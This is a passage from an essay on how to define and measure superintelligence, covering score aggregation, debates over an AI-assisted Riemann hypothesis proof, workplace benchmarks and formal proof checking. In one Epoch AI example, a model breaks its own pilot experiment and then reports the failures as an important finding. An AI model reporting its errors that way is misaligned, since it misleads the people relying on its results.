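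These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although AI companies had since released many stronger models. Some evidence about learning is more recent than the scores. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models which played a complex board game repeatedly showed little sign of learning from experience.

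The total can't identify a superintelligence, because no domain can contribute more than ten points. GPT-5 already gets all ten for mathematics, where the tests run from arithmetic to calculus, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get no more. If we similarly cap each of the invented system's scores at 1.0, its mean falls from 1.84 to 0.8 and it no longer qualifies.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and they say this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. A system that scores 90% on speed adds nine points to its total, and Reynolds asks whether a system that cannot retain new information can be called generally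 intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary mean with a family of means. For scores s₁ to sₙ, expressed as fractions of full marks, the formula is:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati's measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

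| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, but Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. If the replacement were one thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31%, and if it were a millionth of a millionth, about 4%. No memory test could distinguish between these replacement values, so the 16% is very weak evidence about GPT-5, and the 24% depends partly on the same choice.

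Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, since percentages from different sets of tests needn't be comparable. The better argument is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, for example, so a severe weakness in one ability can limit many others. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for scoring 30% on memory storage. Its ordinary mean is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 55%. The larger increase seems closer to the practical value of being able to remember past events.

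However, systems can often work around a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people make up for a model's lack of memory storage by putting a very long text, such as a program's entire code, into its context. They call this a "capability contortion" and say that it uses a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated information. A tester who cares about performance should therefore test whole tasks and score whether the system completes them, with or without a workaround.

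*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each AI system from a battery of test questions, most of which require only some of those abilities. It combines the estimates with a "soft minimum", a smooth formula in which the weakest ability has the most influence. This is sensible when a single task requires all the abilities being combined, because someone who writes well but can't remember what the client asked for will write the wrong report. It makes less sense for combining results from unrelated tasks, because a system that translates badly can still be good at accounting.

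### The dispute after the Riemann proof

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude, the company's AI model. People immediately began arguing over whether this meant superintelligence had arrived. Most of the disagreement was implicitly about how to combine many results into one verdict.

According to Mint, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on November 22, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." Musk didn't state a rule, but his conclusion follows only under the highest-score rule, where one extraordinary result is enough. By that rule, calculators and chess programs were superintelligent long ago. Musk could answer that Claude, unlike a chess program, can do many other things, but then breadth matters too, and a single proof doesn't measure it.

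Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a more careful argument on the same day. In a post quoted by the Hindustan Times, he called the Riemann hypothesis the "absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment" and said the discovery of the atomic bomb was like a homework problem in comparison. He sees the proof as the start of a major change. He argued that models still need specialized knowledge, context and know-how to do well in other fields, but that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

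Wang also starts from the highest score, but uses it to predict the others. Wang assumes that intellectual tasks lie on roughly one scale of difficulty, so a system that can do the hardest one has enough intelligence for the rest. This is a fairly good assumption for humans, since we would expect somebody who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to be able to learn accounting. It is less safe for machines, because the tasks that are hard for them are often not the ones that are hard for people. Running a project for a year, which millions of people do, is much easier for a person than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but it may not be easier for a machine. An advantage of Wang's argument is that it can be tested, by giving a model the knowledge and context that a job requires and seeing whether it can do the job.

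Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Musk with two counterexamples. No car has level-5 autonomy, the ability to drive anywhere and in any conditions a person could, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. No robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV (2026) reports that LeCun called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". His argument relies on the lowest-score rule, or something close to it, because otherwise two failures wouldn't matter beside so many successes.

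One of the three user replies quoted by NDTV pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is true, and 20 hours understates the experience a new driver brings to the task. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and LeCun mentioned billions of hours of driving data. On those figures, the machines have had at least 10,000 times as much experience as the teenager, so LeCun's point about how efficiently people learn still holds.

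Another user replied that superhuman self-driving cars already exist and carry paying customers. This is compatible with what LeCun wrote, because the two define the task differently. Machines may already surpass people at carrying passengers safely around a particular city, but not at the broader task of driving everywhere.

The third user compared LeCun's post to their own mockery of ChatGPT in 2024 for failing to count the Rs in "strawberry". Failures like that can disappear quickly, so a current weakness may not be permanent. But whether a system is already superintelligent depends on its current abilities.

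There was already some evidence that the gap in robotics was closing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in a test with a simulated two-armed robot, more than double Fable 5.1's 27.6%. It also did better than most AI systems designed specifically to control robots. This doesn't refute LeCun, because a simulation is easier than a real kitchen.

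LeCun's examples are also weak as an argument about superintelligence because many definitions cover only cognitive tasks, and tying shoelaces isn't one. Driving is harder to classify, because turning the wheel takes almost no physical skill and the difficulty lies in perceiving and deciding. The dispute would have been clearer if LeCun had chosen from AI's many failures at office work.

### Epoch AI's real-work test

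Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do the organization's own work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

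Epoch's researchers graded the results against requirements they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still regard this as a failure because, on every task, they would have rejected or revised the work if a person had submitted it.

In their examples, one mistake could spoil a piece of work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment.

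A model can have a respectable average score and still produce almost no acceptable work. Suppose that each task has ten requirements, all of which must be met, and that a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten in only 1.3% of tasks, and at 95%, in 60%. A model could therefore improve steadily for a long time while producing hardly anything usable, and then become useful quite suddenly.

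Epoch published a second round in November, a few days before the announcement of the Riemann proof. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the verdict again depended on the comparison group.

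This is evidence against the strong form of Wang's claim. The October models received the kind of context that Wang considers the missing ingredient, and they still made poor judgments. But the evidence comes from only one workplace, and the model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis may have been stronger than those that Epoch tested. Allowing only one attempt is also harsh, because employees usually get comments on a draft and a chance to fix it.

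The models passed no tasks partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. With that task included, the best model would have passed perhaps one task in twelve. Dropping tasks that models have mastered is a reasonable way to keep a test informative, but it keeps the share of tasks passed low however good the models become. A definition of superintelligence based on that share therefore needs either a list of tasks fixed in advance or new tasks drawn at random from the same population.

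The Remote Labor Index measures the percentage of freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, in which an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Human judges compare the two results for each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. This is rapid progress, but the score is still far from "virtually all" projects.

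### Uneven profiles

Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged". Genewein and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues, write that real systems may be jagged relative to humans even if a universal measure of intelligence rises smoothly with computing power.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* found that the systems it tested differed in overall level but had broadly similar strengths. Their strongest abilities included factual memory, language and social cognition, and their weakest included planning actions and tracking objects that are out of sight. If all leading systems share the same weaknesses, running several of them together won't remove them.

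An overall score can still hide differences between companies' models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall ranking would mislead a company choosing a model to write software.

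Scores can also vary widely within a single task. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Whether the model is good at the game depends on the difficulty we choose, much as Stockfish's superiority at chess depends on the positions we test. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) extends the idea to closely related tasks by comparing models' general creativity with their scientific creativity.

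By late 2026, the remaining gaps had become harder to describe. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to turn a small keyboard with colored lights into a game console and wrote six games for it. The article says that the gaps no longer come down to simple errors, but that many tasks still include some part at which the model is well behind people. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes a related gap in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

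Human abilities are uneven too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that AI seems uneven partly because we have made ourselves the standard. If a calculator were the standard, people would look wildly uneven, remarkable at conversation and terrible at arithmetic. The best human mathematician would also fail the lowest-score rule against the best experts in each field, probably by a wider margin than the invented system does. This is a good reason not to demand an even profile, but a superintelligence must still be better than people at nearly everything, since that is what the word means.

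*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than adding up the skills it has. LeCun does this when he compares the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive with the billions a self-driving car needs. But a system may learn programming languages faster than any person and learn to manage people more slowly than a person would, so a tester would still have to combine many learning speeds into one result.

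For a definition that says "virtually all", the most natural rule is to require success on a stated share of whole tasks, such as 95%. A task should count only if the complete result is good enough, so an excellent analysis with a fatal mistake is a failure. The definition should state the required lead separately, because the share doesn't measure it. It should also set a minimum for the remaining 5%, or a system could qualify without being able to do something as important as remembering the previous day. The invented system succeeds on 60% of tasks, so it clearly fails a 95% threshold. If the definition also required it to be at least twice as good as the best expert, its share would drop to 40%, because only mathematics and programming would count.

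## Problems no human has solved

If a test has an answer key, somebody has already answered every question in it. A system that gets full marks has matched the people who wrote the key, and may be faster and cheaper than they are, but its score doesn't show whether it could solve a problem they couldn't. Testing that requires problems nobody has solved.

The top level defined by Morris and colleagues explicitly includes tasks that humans cannot do, since a system that can do one outperforms everyone at it. Their examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making good predictions from huge amounts of data, and communicating with animals. Such tasks are hard to test. If a system translates a whale's song, for example, nobody has another translation to compare it with.

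### Four kinds of unsolved problem

Many problems are open only because hardly anyone has tried to solve them. For example, a mathematician may end a paper with a conjecture that no reader spends a week on. The imaginary group of experts that Genewein and colleagues use as a benchmark would probably solve a large share of these problems in the ten years it is given. A machine that solves one of them saves people time, but it hasn't surpassed them by doing so.

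Other problems are too hard for people to solve without computers, even though people can check the answers. If someone multiplies two 100-digit prime numbers and shows you only the result, you could spend your life looking for the two primes with pencil and paper. But if a computer gives you the primes, you can check them in a few days by multiplying them by hand.

For some problems, people can't check the answers. Suppose a system's answer is that White can force a win in chess from the opening position. Even if the system beat us every time as White, that would show only that it plays better than we do. Similarly, nobody can check a prediction of how a tax reform will affect employment in fifty years until it is too late to use, and even then nobody will know what would have happened without the reform.

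There are also problems that no computer can solve, such as predicting for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. A definition of superintelligence has to leave these out, or nothing could qualify.

It is hard to tell whether an unsolved problem is beyond unaided people or just needs more time. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, which made it look beyond them. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has also drafted a proof, about 900 pages long, without AI assistance. He says the draft has problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, it will turn out that people could solve the Riemann hypothesis with more time.

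Better tools can also make an answer checkable. A computer can check a 17-million-line proof in minutes, though nobody could check it by reading it.

### Scoring without an answer key

In mathematics, the best substitute for an answer key is a proof checker. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the checker that mathematicians use most. A user writes a theorem's statement and proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A proof can cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

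Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one computer program to check another's work isn't circular. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The kernel also applies fixed rules, whereas an AI model estimates what is likely.

However, Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, which may not be the statement people had in mind. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be easy to catch, since nobody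 could prove the false version. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong statement would pass.

Even reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

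The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, the code's headline result is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

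One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture that covers infinitely many cases, and checking the counterexample may take only arithmetic. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Nobody thought their computer was superintelligent, even though it had settled a question that had been open for almost two centuries, because it had done so by trying a lot of numbers.

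The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is more impressive. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches the space around each point. Under the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can send every point back to where it started. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample in three dimensions, so the conjecture is false in three or more. A person can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no map could send both back. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been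 very unlikely to find it.

This way of checking doesn't work for conjectures that are true, because they have no counterexamples. Some counterexamples are also very hard to recognize. For example, a four-dimensional space may refute a conjecture about spheres, but only if somebody proves that it differs from a sphere in a way the conjecture rules out.

Outside mathematics, researchers usually check a proposed solution by experiment. If a system proposes a new use for an existing drug, doctors can give the drug to some patients and not to others and compare the results. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and they can give false results by chance. If researchers test 1,000 useless drugs and accept any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, they will wrongly accept about 50. If a system proposes treatments faster than hospitals can test them, many of its proposals might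 be excellent without anyone knowing which ones.

When no other check is available, testers have to rely on experts. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. That process is far too slow for testing hundreds of results a month. Experts also miss things. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error. And experts may not be able to tell the work of a system that has surpassed them from work that is merely good, especially in fields like philosophy or strategy, where mistakes take years to show.

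### Benchmarks made of open questions

Some researchers have turned unsolved questions into benchmarks. UQ ("unsolved questions") contains 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, on subjects from mathematics to history and science fiction. AI models screen the proposed answers first, since it is often easier to spot a bad answer than to write a good one, and human experts then check those that pass. When UQ came out in August 2025, the best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and experts had confirmed only some of those answers. That result is more than a year old. Also, a question may have gone unanswered because nobody found it interesting rather than because it was hard.

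Epoch AI avoids that difficulty in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research problems that mathematicians have seriously tried to solve. It chooses problems for which a program can check a proposed solution, so the scores don't depend on experts' opinions. This leaves out many of the most important problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, because solving them requires a proof rather than a number or an object that a short program could test.

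Scores on these benchmarks are hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest possible score. A question may have no answer, or may not give enough information to find one. If only 20% of a benchmark's questions are solvable, a system that solves 15% is close to the limit. Scores can still be used to compare systems on the same questions, but no percentage can serve as a threshold for superintelligence.

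### What AI models solved in 2026

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, formed by joining two equilateral triangles along a side. Erdős conjectured that, for large n, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that independent mathematicians checked the proof. It also describes a study, published in November, in which another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts.

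Another result concerns how many multiplications it takes to multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.37. In October 2026, an OpenAI model found methods with exponents as close as we like to 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper, released by OpenAI on November 24, in which a model proved that no method can do better.

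The second result is more surprising, because proving that no fast method exists is usually much harder than finding one. The proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number 2.25 than by a proof of any exponent above 2. The model's argument starts from a different task, checking several lists for repeated entries. It shows that a faster way to multiply matrices would let us shrink the networks that perform this task to a size mathematicians already knew was impossible.

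Decades of human work on algorithms and their limits led up to both results. Lean has checked the lower bound only for calculations that don't use division, while the paper also covers those that do. This gap matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in the 1970s that division can't improve it. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, which contradicts the lower bound. The machine-checked proof is a strong reason to think that Sun is wrong.

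On December 4, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if we can stretch and bend one into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases or corners. The conjecture says that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many counterexamples. The main paper distinguishes them from the ordinary sphere using Khovanov homology, an algebraic calculation that would give the same result for both if they were smoothly equivalent.

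The papers run to about 465 pages, but IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* explains that the Lean proof takes a different route and shows only that a counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The checker accepted the proof in a separate build, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu told Nature that the proof contains new ideas but also builds partly on his own work, 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports. Another mathematician, Paul Wedrich, said that people had only just started to study the details.

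### The Riemann proof

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. When s is 2, the sum is about 1.645. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis says that wherever else the function is zero, the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

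Levent Alpöge started working intensively on the problem with Claude on October 6, 2026, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. They made the decisive breakthrough about six weeks later, on November 15, and reached a more general version the next day. Alpöge chose the general direction and looked for ways to combine existing methods. He says that Claude far surpassed him in the last stage, when it proposed important ideas, and that the proof uses some mathematics he hasn't mastered. This doesn't settle whether the model itself was learning during those weeks.

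On November 20, Alpöge published the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. He had also mentioned a write-up of more than 250,000 pages, but later told people that this number was a joke. Formal proofs used to be much shorter and take much longer:

| Formal proof | Lines of code | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years by people |
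| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days by AI, from a known proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17.4 million | about six weeks, including finding the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | about 76,000 | posted five days after the first version |

A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to read the first version. The compact version would take about five weeks at the same pace, although its lines may be harder to follow. Computational Complexity (2026) mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Nobody can calculate this factor for the Riemann hypothesis yet because nobody has finished a human-readable proof.

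The Lean community checked the proof much more thoroughly than most proofs are checked. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The statement was easier to trust because it was already in Mathlib. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described their formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before there was a proof, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

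Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest checker finished in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a computer running 64 threads. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it to the assumptions.

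Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result on a different university's computers. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped to check its own proof. However, the verdicts came from the checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, as other people have. The compact version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on November 25 passed the same kinds of tests within a day.

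### From a famous problem to superintelligence

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI has exceeded people at some kinds of mathematics. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, far longer than the ten years Genewein and colleagues give their experts. In March 2026, Tao said on a podcast that people value such problems because they are fairly sure solving them takes a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. But concluding from this proof that AI is superintelligent requires several more assumptions.

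The solved problems may not be typical of the problems AI has tried, because companies announce successes and seldom publish a list of failures. If each of OpenAI's 722 papers solved one problem, its model's success rate would be 72% if it tried 1,000 problems and 0.7% if it tried 100,000. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found another new result in the attempt. If the company had published only the new result, readers would not have known about the failure. Selective publication can also hide successes. Nature learned that Alpöge had obtained results similar to OpenAI's on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and decided not to publish them.

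Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, argues in a post quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann hypothesis is a special case. People could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, he says, but this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. This is a good reply to the charge of picking easy problems after the fact, but it doesn't show how often the same system would fail at problems of similar difficulty.

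Failures matter less in mathematics than elsewhere. A system that fails 999 times and succeeds once has still solved the problem, because a proof checker can reject the 999 bad proofs. A surgeon or diplomat with that record would do serious harm. The same success rate can therefore be superhuman in one field and useless in another, depending on whether someone can recognize the good answer before acting on it.

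This makes it risky to generalize from mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, which he says includes improving AI itself. Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis won't generalize far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models may struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible because a wedding plan is hard to test. The couple gets only one attempt, and "everyone had a good time" is hard to define formally. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could become superhuman in every field with a reliable check and remain uneven in the rest. Whether that would be enough for "virtually all" tasks depends on how many important tasks have such a check.

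Another assumption is that the system deserves the credit. People chose the Riemann hypothesis, knew it was worth proving and had written its formal statement. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge unusually adept at getting AI to prove new theorems. Persiflage suspects that his success comes partly from that skill and partly from better models and more computing power, but doesn't know how much each contributed. If his skill mattered a great deal, a team of one person and one model surpassed the world's mathematicians, and we can't conclude that the model would have done so by itself.

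We could test this by giving the same model to less skilled users, or by running it without a user. GPT-5.5 Pro's reproduction of the Erdős result is evidence that a model can sometimes do the work alone. But the researchers already knew that a disproof existed and that AI could find it. An independent system would have to choose a good problem itself and decide when to give up, which are large parts of a mathematician's job. It would be more convincing if a system chose a hundred questions, and experts who didn't know that a machine had chosen them found most of them worth answering.

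### Whether people have to understand a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann proof is less of an achievement than it seems, even if it is correct, because a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, mathematicians had to grasp the main ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it, and they could then pass those ideas on. A proof also gives people a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can go through it themselves. The seventeen million lines of code in the Riemann proof don't help anyone do this.

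We lose something when a program reports that a proof is valid, because we have to trust the program, the computer and the people who say they ran it. We can run it again ourselves, but we still don't learn why the theorem is true. Persiflage also tells students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics isn't a race to prove something first by pressing buttons.

But people often find out that something is true before they can explain why. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone discovered how. By November 21, mathematicians had excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis and could use it in other proofs, although nobody could explain the argument from beginning to end. Rubinstein's guide to the proof is meant to explain it, but the second draft, dated November 22, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. The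 standard defense of ordinary proofs also supports the machine's. As De Toffoli and Duede explain, informal proofs usually have gaps, and people usually trust them anyway because somebody could in principle turn them into complete formal ones. If that is what makes an ordinary proof trustworthy, it is odd to deny that the formal version is a proof.

Whether we call the code a "proof" matters little for a definition of superintelligence. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, notes that definitions of AGI and ASI focus on the tasks a system can perform and not on how it performs them. On that approach, explaining a proof is another cognitive task, and testers can score it separately. A system that could prove everything would be very powerful, but if it couldn't explain its proofs, it would fail at something good teachers do every day. Testers could measure how much a group of mathematicians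 understands after a month with the machine's explanation and compare the result with that from a human expert's explanation. AI is already helping with this task, since Rubinstein wrote the guide with three AI tools.

Intelligibility matters more for open-endedness, which requires a system's products to be learnable as well as new. The first version of the Riemann proof was new, but no person could learn much from it. People may be able to learn more from the compact version, so whether a system counts as open-ended could depend on how well someone has edited its work.

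### What no system can solve

Some problems would remain unsolved however intelligent a system became. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always predicted this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if we ran it on its own code. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. If we run D on its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H's prediction is wrong. No program can therefore predict correctly in every case.

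This result applies to any AI that runs on a computer. It rules out a single method that predicts the behavior of every program, but it doesn't prevent an AI from predicting the behavior of a great many programs, including nearly all the ones people care about.

Mathematics has a similar limit. Unverifiable World's *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains that a program can always check a proof, but in sufficiently rich areas of mathematics, no program can reliably tell when a statement has no proof. Lean could therefore confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no general method could have told Alpöge in October whether a proof existed. In simpler areas, such as the theory of whole numbers with only addition, a program can settle every statement.

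Other problems, such as matrix multiplication, are solvable but take a minimum amount of work. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any exact arithmetic procedure for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, that is about 3 million. The textbook method uses about 1.07 billion, so a superintelligence would have plenty of room to improve on it, but it couldn't multiply the matrices exactly with only 2 million.

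We should be careful about treating unproved limits as permanent, because a better mathematician may refute them. Computer scientists have proved relatively few strong lower bounds and often rely on conjectures instead. One such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis in 2026.

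Physics also limits how a superintelligence could solve some problems. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. At room temperature, erasing one bit of a computer's memory takes at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules. If an ordinary computer erased one bit for each key it tried, trying them all would take more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the encryption, but it couldn't break it by trying every key this way.

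Genewein and colleagues stress that ASI wouldn't be omnipotent and might not be able to cure aging or restore the climate. Even where a cure exists, doctors would still have to wait five years to learn how many patients are alive five years after treatment, however fast the ASI thinks.

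## What it means for an agent to update its state

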